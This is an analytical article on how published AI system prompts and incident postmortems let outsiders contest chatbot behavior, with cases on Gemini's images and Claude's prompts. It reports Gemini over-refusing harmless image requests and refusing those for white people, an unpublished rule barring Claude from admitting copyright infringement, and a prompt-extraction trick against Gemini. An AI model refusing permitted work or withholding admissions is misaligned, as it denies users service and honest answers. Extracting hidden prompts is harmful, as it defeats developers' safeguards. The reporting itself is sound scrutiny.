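# Published system prompts and incident postmortems as material for contesting AI behavior

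## What system prompts and postmortems reveal, and why a challenge needs stated reasons

Companies that run AI chatbots start every conversation with a system prompt, a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, such as the assistant's name, which tools it may use, and how it should handle a question about an election. Users normally do not see this text, but a few companies now publish some of their prompts, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which makes Grok. Companies have also published postmortems, which is what engineers call accounts of what went wrong, why, and what the company will change. Google published one in February 2024, after Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, and OpenAI did in the spring of 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

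Journalists, researchers, users, plaintiffs and state attorneys general have since quoted both kinds of document back at the companies. They use them to contest decisions, which means arguing against the reasons given for a decision before someone who can change it. How well this works depends on how much of a chatbot's behavior comes from text outsiders can read, and on whether anyone has to listen to an argument about that text.

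### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. Several layers of control, set by different people at different times, shape the answer.

The oldest layer is the base model. A developer trains a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. In an example from Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany. Given a question about abortion, it would presumably continue like the web pages where such questions tend to appear. Outsiders can read nothing in this layer because the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their weights closed,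 and a list of billions of numbers would not amount to a reason anyway.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first shows the model questions paired with good responses. Then the model writes several answers to the same prompt (Timoneda gives between four and nine), human annotators rank them, and a second model learns to imitate the rankings. The second model's score serves as a reward signal that makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less. At this stage, a chatbot can learn to take a side on abortion, lay out both positions, or decline to answer. Annotators also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth. Readers can't see any of this in a system prompt. In its postmortem on the flattering update, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in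 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Annotators need rules, and some companies publish theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls its constitution are behavior specifications, public documents that describe how each company intends its models to behave. Outsiders can read these documents in full, but annotators also use their own judgment when applying them to tens of thousands of prompts.

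The system prompt then shapes the model's behavior as it answers. It often has more than one author. The company that built the model writes the first instructions, a firm that builds a health app on the model adds more, and users may add their own preferences. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) calls the result a "prompt stack" and notes that its authors cannot fully see one another's instructions. If the health app's instructions steer the model away from abortion, the user and the model's developer may both be unaware of it.

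The model may also search the web, for instance on abortion law, or draw on what it has stored about the user from earlier conversations. Developers train their models to give such material little authority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reprints a ranking that puts the system prompt at the top, the user's message below it, and web results at the bottom. The material still affects the answer. When Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, experts quoted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) said that both its instructions and the material it aggregates had probably played a part. Finally, a classifier can block the question before it reaches the model, and a filter can alter the answer before it reaches the user, and neither leaves a trace the user could inspect.

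Timoneda measured the outputs of six chatbots in 7,500 scripted conversations. The users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they mentioned in small talk before asking their question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and matched it to every user's politics. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their reticence about abortion is a policy, not an inability. Timoneda notes that an outsider usually cannot tell whose policy it is or which layer it is in.

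Outsiders can read the behavior specification, where there is one, and some of the system prompt. Most companies publish no prompt, and a published prompt can be much shorter than the deployed prompt, the full text that the model receives in use. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts Anthropic published for Claude models with leaked texts for the same models. The published versions averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify that the leaks were complete or genuine, but in four of the five pairs, between 76 and 94 percent of the published text, counted in five-word runs, appeared verbatim in the leaked file, which is evidence in their favor. Most of the extra text was instructions for using tools. Safety policy filled about a third of the published words and about 9 percent of the leaked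 ones, so someone who read only the published prompts would overestimate how much of the instructions concerned safety. The missing words may matter little for the abortion question, but they could matter a lot if they include the rules on when to search and which sources to trust.

### How much a few sentences can change

All of this would be of minor interest if models paid little attention to their prompts. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested six commercial models, a flagship and a cheaper one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model a description of the person it was talking to, drawn from a list of 50 (a Christian, a socialist, a union leader), and placed it either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative the text was. Write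 $s_{i,j}$ for the negative sentiment in a description of group $j$ meant for audience $i$. The bias for that group is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j},$$

so a model that describes centrists in the same tone to everybody scores zero on centrists. Averaging over all the groups gives one figure for each placement.

The figure was higher for five of the six models when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, identified the audience. The difference was 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is large for a score that programs of this type normally give as a probability between 0 and 1. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at −0.003. The effect is clearer in the texts than in the numbers. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic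 inequality and worker exploitation". When the user's own message said this instead, the model wrote that centrists "typically occupy the middle ground of the political spectrum".

In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants, disaster relief and legal aid. Again, the system prompt usually moved the ranking further from the one the model gave without information about the user; Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients and began using dialect when the system prompt identified the user as Black.

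The title's claim that position causes the gap is less secure than these results suggest. The system-prompt version named the audience and then added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's version had only "I am" followed by the description. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra instruction rather than from position. This hardly matters for reading published prompts, since either way a sentence or two that no user would see changed how the model spoke about other people. The models' age is a bigger limitation, as all six date from 2024.

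*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models, run in May 2026. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered 70 political questionnaire items ten times under an ordinary prompt and ten times under each of 12 personas, for 63,700 answers in all. The personas were paragraphs of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, each describing a set of beliefs, and they ranged from moderate to hardline. The choice of persona accounted for about 88 percent of the variance in scores on economic questions and 93 percent on questions of progress versus tradition, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent on either. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, the average score for liberty fell from about 56 out of 100 to about 6.

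These percentages need some care because a share of variance reflects the experiment's design about as much as it reflects the models. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they partly built in a large share by writing personas to cover the ideological range. The models also had to pick one of five fixed labels for each item. In an earlier audit they cite, which kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variance. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which used another design, puts the share that an assigned persona explains at roughly 11 to 25 percent, with most of the remainder coming from differences between the individual questions. The direction of the effect is better supported. Every persona moved the answers in the expected direction, and a neutral persona of the same length moved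 the one model that received it by about 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the extreme political personas.

The system prompts companies actually use are long documents full of mild and sometimes conflicting instructions, not hardline personas, and the evidence on their effects is much messier. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers on what system-level instructions can achieve and found conflicting claims. Some studies report that explicit values in a prompt reduce unsafe answers, while others report that models lose track of instructions in long prompts, or follow a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. The reviewers warn that policymakers who treat a prompt's text as a stand-in for the model's behavior risk a "false sense of control". A published prompt is good evidence of what a company wanted but weaker evidence of why the model gave a particular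 answer.

### What a reason is good for

American administrative law, which governs how government agencies make decisions, shows why evidence of what a company wanted is still worth having. The classic case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred stock while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission approved a plan under which all other preferred stock would convert into shares of the new company, while the managers had to surrender theirs at cost plus 4 percent interest. It found no fraud, but said that the courts' existing principles of fairness forbade such purchases. The Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, about the strategic position that managers enjoy during a reorganization.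 The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it, and an agency's order must be judged by the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

This rule is stricter than the one for other public bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment that rests on the wrong reasons. But a court may not supply a missing reason for an agency, because Congress gave the decision to the agency, and the judge would be making it in the agency's place.

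Forty years later, in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the Supreme Court considered how good an agency's reasons have to be. A federal agency had required automatic seatbelts or airbags in all new cars and then withdrew the requirement. According to Pierce (2026), the agency lost because it had failed to consider an alternative to withdrawal and had relied on a finding that the evidence contradicted. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that the agency "gave no explanation at all" for not keeping the airbags. An agency that changes course must give a "reasoned analysis", a phrase that McKarcher (2012) traces to an earlier lower-court judge.

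When a body states its reason for a decision, critics can test that reason. They can compare it with the facts, which is how the seatbelt rule's defenders won, or with the body's own rules, because American courts have held since 1954 that federal agencies must follow their own regulations. They can also ask whether the body treated similar cases the same way. In *Chenery*, some 6,000 other holders of preferred stock kept the benefits that the managers lost, although the managers had bought on no better terms than anyone else, and the Court looked for a reason that could justify singling them out.

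Each of these moves has a counterpart in challenges to chatbots. Timoneda's experiment tests whether a chatbot treats like cases alike, using users who differ only in their politics. The 35 percent figure for Claude shows a difference in treatment but not whether Anthropic intended it. The figure would also be evidence of a broken rule if it contradicted a published promise to treat users evenly. The company would then have to dispute the measurement, defend an exception or fix the model. People can and do complain about a chatbot's answers without such a document, but they have a harder time showing that an answer was wrong by the company's own standards.

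The analogy with a private company is limited in several ways. Companies have no general duty to give reasons. They publish prompts mostly by choice, apart from narrow arrangements such as the European Union's code of practice, under which developers of the most advanced models give their system prompts to evaluators. A company can also delete a line from a prompt without owing anyone a reasoned analysis of the change. There is also no body whose job is to review the reasons. The managers in *Chenery* had a court that could send the order back, whereas a user with a grievance can turn to the company's feedback form, the press, or a court or regulator whose powers rest on some other law. To address this gap, *AISPA* (2026) proposes that third parties audit system prompts in confidence. This would supply a reviewer, but one without a court's power to set anything aside.

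System prompts and postmortems also differ from an agency's opinion. In law, an agency's stated grounds are the grounds of its order. A line in a system prompt is only a possible cause of an answer, and the critic still has to show that the model acted on it. A company writes a postmortem after the incident, with its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit in mind, and under *Chenery* a court would give no weight to a justification written so late. In most postmortems, however, the company disowns the behavior and names a cause instead of justifying it. The critic then has to test whether that cause is true and complete, and the evidence is usually on the company's own servers.

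### Four questions for each case

Disclosures by AI companies vary so much in kind that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What did the company disclose? A published prompt covers a single layer. A postmortem can reach into post-training, where no prompt would help, but it covers only what the company chose to tell.
2. Could anyone outside the company check it? A commit history, the dated public record of every change to the files in a code repository such as GitHub, fixes when a published prompt changed. It does not prove that the model was running on that text. Leaked prompts and repeated tests of the chatbot can narrow the gap.
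3. Who used the disclosure, and in what forum? A line that makes a news story may do little in court, where a plaintiff has to connect it to a harm.
4. What changed as a result? A company may alter a prompt, retrain a model, or publish more than it did before, and it may have been planning to do so anyway.

A successful challenge to stated reasons may not change the outcome. After the managers won in 1943, the Commission reconsidered the case, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court let stand in 1947. A company can likewise rewrite the sentence that drew the complaint without changing the chatbot's behavior.

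## Google's explanation of the Gemini images, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to make pictures of people. Gemini passed each request to Imagen 2, a separate image model. Within three weeks, users on X were sharing results that were plainly wrong. One account asked for a portrait of a Founding Father of America and got a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man, and other users got Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Gemini also refused requests, and the newsletter Stratechery noted that it seemed to refuse every request for a picture of a white man, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

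It is unclear how common any of this was. A Washington Post reporter tried Gemini shortly before the images stopped, and described the results in a story that the Anchorage Daily News ran as *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Requests for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple all produced white people. None of those requests named a race or a period, so the results show only that Gemini still drew white people for some requests. The reporter also pointed out that some of the mocked pictures were less absurd than they looked, because several of the cardinals in contention to succeed Pope Francis were Black and there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

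Google first responded on X. On Wednesday, February 21, its communications team wrote that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", because people around the world use Gemini, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google designed its image tools to reflect its global users and would "continue to do this for open-ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog, as Fortune (2024) reported. On Thursday Google stopped Gemini from making images of people, and on Friday it published a longer explanation.

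### Two causes and no decision-maker

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, signed the explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known failures of earlier image tools, such as violent or sexual pictures, and to work well for users all over the world, who might want to see people of more than one ethnicity when they ask for football players. But the tuning for variety did not account for subjects that "should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of the Founding Fathers. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and mistook harmless requests for sensitive ones, which explains the refusals. Raghavan said Google had intended neither result and promised "extensive testing" before Gemini generated images of people again.

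Raghavan's explanation is a better statement of reasons than most corporate apologies. He admitted to a policy, gave its purpose and said where it should stop. He said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should "absolutely get a response that accurately reflects what you ask for". Anyone can test that promise by typing in such a request, and an inaccurate response would fail Google's own standard.

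Google gave much less detail about how the failure happened. "Tuning" could mean retraining the model, editing its system prompt, or changing the user's request before it reached Imagen 2, and readers interpreted it differently. Michigan Public (2024) put its summary under a heading about a "fine-tuning" error, which suggests training. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, blamed fine-tuning in one sentence and "software guardrails that sit atop the model" in the next. These are different layers, so where a critic would have to look for the faulty instruction depends on which one was at fault.

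The sentence about caution is incomplete in a similar way. A model's weights do not change on their own after release, so if Gemini became more cautious over time, someone had retrained it, edited its instructions or tightened a filter. Raghavan did not say who, when or why. He also did not say who had approved the tuning to show a range of people, whether anyone had tested it on historical subjects before launch, or what any tests had found. He published no prompt, test result or internal rule with the post. The Associated Press called it a "partial explanation" in a story that WSVN published as *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

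### How Gemini rewrote requests

Journalists and outside experts supplied most of what the public knows about the missing step. About two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev posted on LinkedIn a way to get Gemini to reveal its system prompt for pictures. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, he observed that when Google modified a user's request, it explicitly added mentions of different ethnicities, and he suggested that this overcompensated for a bias in the training data. Gostev had found the probable cause of the problem images before most people had seen them.

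Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, gave the Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might be adding terms to users' requests behind the scenes, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might be generating more pictures than it showed, perhaps ten, and displaying the four with the darkest skin. The images of the Founding Fathers fit the first explanation better, because sorting can only choose among pictures already generated, and an image model is unlikely to draw a signer of the Declaration of Independence in a headdress unless something in the request calls for one.

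Later reporting also pointed to prompt rewriting. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) notes that Bloomberg traced the problem to changes Google made to users' prompts without their knowledge. Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account, though it is openly hostile to the company's diversity policies and relies on anonymous employees. In this account, Gemini recognized that a user wanted a picture and sent the request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite such requests. That model turned "Show me an auto mechanic" into requests for an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American man in a hard hat, and so on. The image model checked these requests against the safety rules, drew the pictures, checked them again and returned them.

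The smaller model was trained on examples that a third model had written while following a several-page "preamble" on diversity. If Solana's sources are right, "tuning" was literally accurate, because Google had trained the rewriting model. But the training began with pages of ordinary prose, which anyone could have read and disputed if Google had released them.

The accounts differ on where the instruction was and what caused the refusals. Gostev's finding suggests that the instruction was in Gemini's own system prompt, whereas Solana's sources said it was in a separate model's training. Platformer blamed the rewriting for the refusals as well, while Raghavan attributed them to a separate cause. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* noted that Google had not confirmed the instructions. There is good evidence that Gemini rewrote requests, but nobody outside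 Google can say what the instruction was or where it was.

The technique was not new. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image tool DALL-E would diversify the people it drew whenever a request, such as "firefighter", did not specify race or gender. A system that looks only for missing words would treat "Founding Father" the same way, even though the Founding Fathers' race and gender are known. It also needs to check whether the subject already determines who should be in the picture. Raghavan's phrase about cases that should not show a range is consistent with a system that lacks this check.

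### Who challenged Google, and with what

The first critics had little evidence besides the pictures. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", the New York Post put one of the images on its front page, and House Republicans shared the page with the caption "Joe Biden's America". These critics could show that the pictures were wrong but not what had caused the errors, and most of the argument was about the cause.

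In India, the junior technology minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar warned of a possible breach of the country's information technology law, Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. He was complaining about a text answer on whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, which Raghavan's account of image tuning did not cover. The closest Raghavan came to addressing it was a general warning that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and hot-button topics, and that he could not promise it would never again produce offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, who studies bias in image generators, objected to that disclaimer in Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. A company can use such a disclaimer to excuse almost any future failure.

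Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further than Raghavan in one respect by telling staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". His memo of February 27, which Albergotti published in full, covered text as well as images; in one notorious answer, Gemini had equated Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised a review of the episode, structural changes, new product guidelines and better testing before launches. But he named no cause, and Solana complained that he had not even described what had gone wrong.

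Congress got involved more slowly. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee, under Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Google's parent company, Alphabet, as part of a longer investigation into alleged bias in the technology industry. *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* (Goba, 2025) reports that the subpoena sought communications from or regarding the executive branch. Those might show whether the Biden administration had pressured the company, but they would be little help in establishing whether Google's engineers had tried the tool on historical subjects.

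### Ideology or carelessness

Google's critics on the right attributed the pictures to people who cared more about diversity than the truth. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, quoted former employees who blamed a corporate culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above excellence. Solana had more specific evidence from sources who told him that the team knew about the problem before launch. One estimated that the people working on the safety system spent half their engineering hours on diversity. Solana wrote that after the scandal, the team was troubled mainly by the images of Black and Asian Nazis, because they offended people of color, and not by the absence of white people from historical images.

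These claims are serious, but they come from unnamed people, reported by a writer with a strong view, and they don't show that anyone planned the failure. None of Solana's sources could name a person responsible for it. Solana himself concluded that Google's politics were a symptom of a larger problem, which was that nobody was in charge.

The other reading is that Google was correcting a real bias and did it badly. Image models learn from pictures scraped from the web and tend to reproduce its stereotypes. When Washington Post reporters asked Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, for a person receiving social services, it generated only non-white people, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that its staff probably lacked the time and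 resources to do it properly. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Bloomberg's sources said Google reviewed the feature internally several times before launch but missed some of the ways it could go wrong.

Other companies had similar trouble. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that critics also attacked Meta's image tool for producing racially diverse Founding Fathers. The leaked system prompt for OpenAI's tool told it to "use all different descents with equal probability", yet when Albergotti asked for a group of orthopedic surgeons, he got five white men. The tool also refused to draw a beautiful white model. Since a plain written instruction could fail this badly at OpenAI, a conspiracy isn't needed to explain why Google's instruction overshot.

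Google and its critics agree that the company deliberately made Gemini show a range of people. Krawczyk said so before the pause, and Raghavan said so after it. The two sides disagree about whether anyone at Google knew this would produce historically inaccurate images and launched the feature anyway. If ideology was to blame, the launch review should contain the bad pictures, or warnings about them, and a decision to go ahead. If carelessness was to blame, the list of test requests should contain few popes or Vikings. Google released neither the review nor the list, so outsiders cannot check Raghavan's statement that "this wasn't what we intended."

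Carelessness is the better explanation on the public evidence, mainly because Meta's tool made the same mistake and even Solana's sources described disorder. But there were reports of warnings before launch, which would make the failure closer to recklessness if the reports are true. The pattern of refusals also weakens the explanation. A model that is merely too cautious about race should refuse requests for Black people about as often as requests for white people, and users reported that Gemini did not. Raghavan's second cause does not explain the difference. Careless instructions could still produce it, for instance if they listed which groups to add and never mentioned white people, but this can't be checked without the text of the instructions.

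### What Google changed

A few days after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back in a "couple of weeks, few weeks", according to PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. Images of people returned six months later, at the end of August 2024, with a newer model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying users. Those users could try Raghavan's examples themselves but still could not read the instructions behind the pictures.

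In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would move the Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, closer to where the company builds its models. Google was also standardizing the requirements for launching AI features and investing more in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These steps match the promises in the February memo, and Solana's sources had named the Responsible AI team as the main champion of the rewriting system. But Pichai presented the changes as continuing a year of restructuring and did not mention the images, so it is hard to say how much of the reorganization the scandal caused. He also did not report what the promised review had found.

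### The executive order of July 2025

Seventeen months later, the White House used the pictures to justify restricting which language models federal agencies can buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A vendor that breaks the resulting contract terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order's opening section justifies these rules with three examples. In the first, "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy".

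Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler Pass Trump's Anti-Woke AI Test* identified the unnamed model as apparently Gemini. The other examples seem to be Gemini too, although the order introduces them as "another AI model" and "yet another case". One is a refusal to celebrate white people's achievements, which matches a headline in Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The other is an answer that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, which The New Republic's *AI Doesn’t Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* traces to a Gemini reply about Caitlyn Jenner. The examples may therefore reflect one product's problems over about a month rather than a pattern across the industry.

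The order does not mention Raghavan's account, either to dispute it or to argue that good intentions are no excuse. It asserts its own explanation and cites no evidence. Its claim that Google trained a model to produce diversity is close to what Raghavan had admitted. It also claims that Google ranked diversity above accuracy, which he had denied, and no public evidence settles whether Google did. When the order came out, AI scholars told Michigan Public, in *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), that there was no proof that any major chatbot's makers had intentionally designed it to give liberal answers.

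Raghavan and the White House both wanted historical pictures to be accurate, so they had little left to dispute there. They differ over requests for a picture of a person walking a dog. Google's reason for showing a range of people in that case was that its users come from everywhere and the request doesn't specify who the person is, so no historical fact is at stake. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, which appears to condemn that practice as well, but its arguments about truth and accuracy don't explain why. It also doesn't mention the stereotypes that Google was trying to correct. The strongest point against Google is the unequal treatment in the second example, where the model refused a request for one race that it granted for others. Raghavan's explanation does not answer that objection.

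The example also fits the rule awkwardly. The order covers models that generate natural-language responses, and leaves to later guidance whether agencies should apply its principles to other kinds of AI. Gemini's rewriting step probably falls under this definition, but Imagen 2, which generated the images, does not. The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgments, so a vendor's liability may depend on intent, which nobody could establish in Gemini's case.

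The rule exempts judgments that the user asked for or that are "readily accessible to the end user", and vendors can meet the requirement by disclosing a system prompt or similar documents. The Office of Management and Budget later set out the terms in its memo M-26-04. Under such a rule, Google would have been most vulnerable in February 2024 for rewriting people's requests without telling them, and publishing the preamble might have been its best defense.

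## Anthropic's published system prompts, from August 2024

Google never released the instructions behind Gemini's pictures, but Anthropic began explaining Claude's system prompts in March 2024, when Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, went through one in public. On August 26 Anthropic added the prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its online documentation. All three were dated July 12, and Anthropic promised to keep the page up to date, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). He has written about the prompts ever since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* called the release a first for the industry and reported that Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced it on X without giving a reason.

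The published prompts apply to Claude's website and apps, but not to the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic also does not publish the prompts for its programming and office tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The API's exclusion matters because Anthropic uses the app's prompt to patch weaknesses in its models. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model when it was released in June 2026, had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the app's prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Its assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July, found that the model handled harmful requests better with the app's safety instructions than through the API without a prompt. People who use Claude through another company's product get similar protections only if that company writes its own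 instructions.

Anthropic also publishes only some of the prompts its apps use. The index page, *System prompts*, now states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which runs in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on versions it does not publish.

Anthropic dates every entry and marks the words that changed on at least one page, *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2026). The documentation exists in several languages, but the prompts are in English. Willison copied the entries into a GitHub repository where readers can compare any two versions, as he explained in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), a post about Fable 5.1. He took the dates of the older versions from Anthropic, so his commit history is not independent evidence of when those changes happened. Since September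 2026, however, a program has checked Anthropic's pages daily. It summarizes each change with an OpenAI model, because Willison does not trust Claude to summarize its own instructions.

### Politics, flattery and copyright

In July 2024 Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help people express widely held views "regardless of its own views", and to answer controversial questions without claiming to present objective facts. By 2026 this had grown into a section on even-handedness. When a user asks Claude to argue for a position, Claude should give the best case the position's defenders would make and end with the opposing view, even if it agrees with the position. Since April 2026 it may also decline to answer yes or no on a contested issue. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) attributes this addition to people who like to force a one-word answer out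 of a chatbot and post the screenshot.

The later entries in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) go further. On October 30, four days before the American midterm elections, Anthropic added a rule that Claude must treat politicians and parties on every side with "the same willingness to answer, the same effort, and the same tone". If a user mentioned belonging to a party, Claude was told not to answer a voting question by pointing to that party's candidate. On November 9, six days after the vote, Anthropic relaxed the rules slightly to let Claude name a candidate who fits the views and priorities a user has described. Claude still may not recommend a party or fill out a ballot.

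The new rules may also be relevant to Timoneda's abortion test, in which Claude answered few users except strong conservatives. Since October 30, the Opus 5 prompt has included the statement that Claude "treats all users the same way". The same result on Opus 5 would seem to contradict that statement. Anyone repeating the test would need to use the app, because the prompt does not apply to the API. Anthropic could reply that the statement comes from a passage about voting and was never meant to cover abortion.

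Anthropic has added instructions against flattery to its published prompts and later removed them. In July 2024, it instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to open its answers with "Certainly!" or "Absolutely!". In May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI's trouble with a flattering ChatGPT, it ended the Claude 4 prompts with an instruction to skip praise such as calling a question great or profound (Willison 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). Neither instruction appears in the published Fable 5 prompt of June 2026. Anthropic may have trained the habit out of the model or moved the instruction into unpublished text.

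Anthropic's copyright rules for Claude 4 were in the unpublished web search instructions, which Willison read in a leaked copy. Claude could quote a source once per answer, in fewer than 15 words, and could never reproduce song lyrics. It was also never to "apologize or admit to any copyright infringement", even if a user accused it. The stated reason was that Claude is not a lawyer, which is fair, since a chatbot's opinion on infringement is worth little. But the rule also protects Anthropic, and the official prompt did not include it. Anthropic has been more candid in the published text about another awkward subject, its suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with export controls. Claude is told to confirm the suspension if anyone asks.

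### What a change can show

Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did what they forbid. A new line in a prompt shows what Anthropic was worried about on a given date, but it is much harder to work out why, or what a deletion means.

The prompt for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, has long new passages on copyright. Under the rules in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude does not draw known cartoon characters or reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books, except songs and poems first published before 1929. The rules appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

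The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to the lawsuit, but two facts weaken that inference. Anthropic had already banned lyrics in its unpublished search instructions 16 months earlier, so the new text partly moved an old rule into the core prompt and extended it to drawings. Also, the published Opus 5 prompts of October 30 and November 9 still contain no rule on lyrics. A response to the lawsuit would probably have covered both models, although an unpublished version of the Opus 5 prompt may contain the rule.

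Willison also found a simple way to check whether Anthropic uses the published text. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. Claude recognizes Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words, which a model would be very unlikely to do by chance.

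Readers can easily misjudge a deletion, as one minor style rule shows. In February 2026, the Opus 4.6 prompt told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7 in April, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The line returned with Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September, with the added explanation that such words "come off as disingenuous". Drew Breunig, who also writes about system prompts, treats the line as a quick fix in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. Either Opus 4.7 never lost the habit or later models picked it up again.

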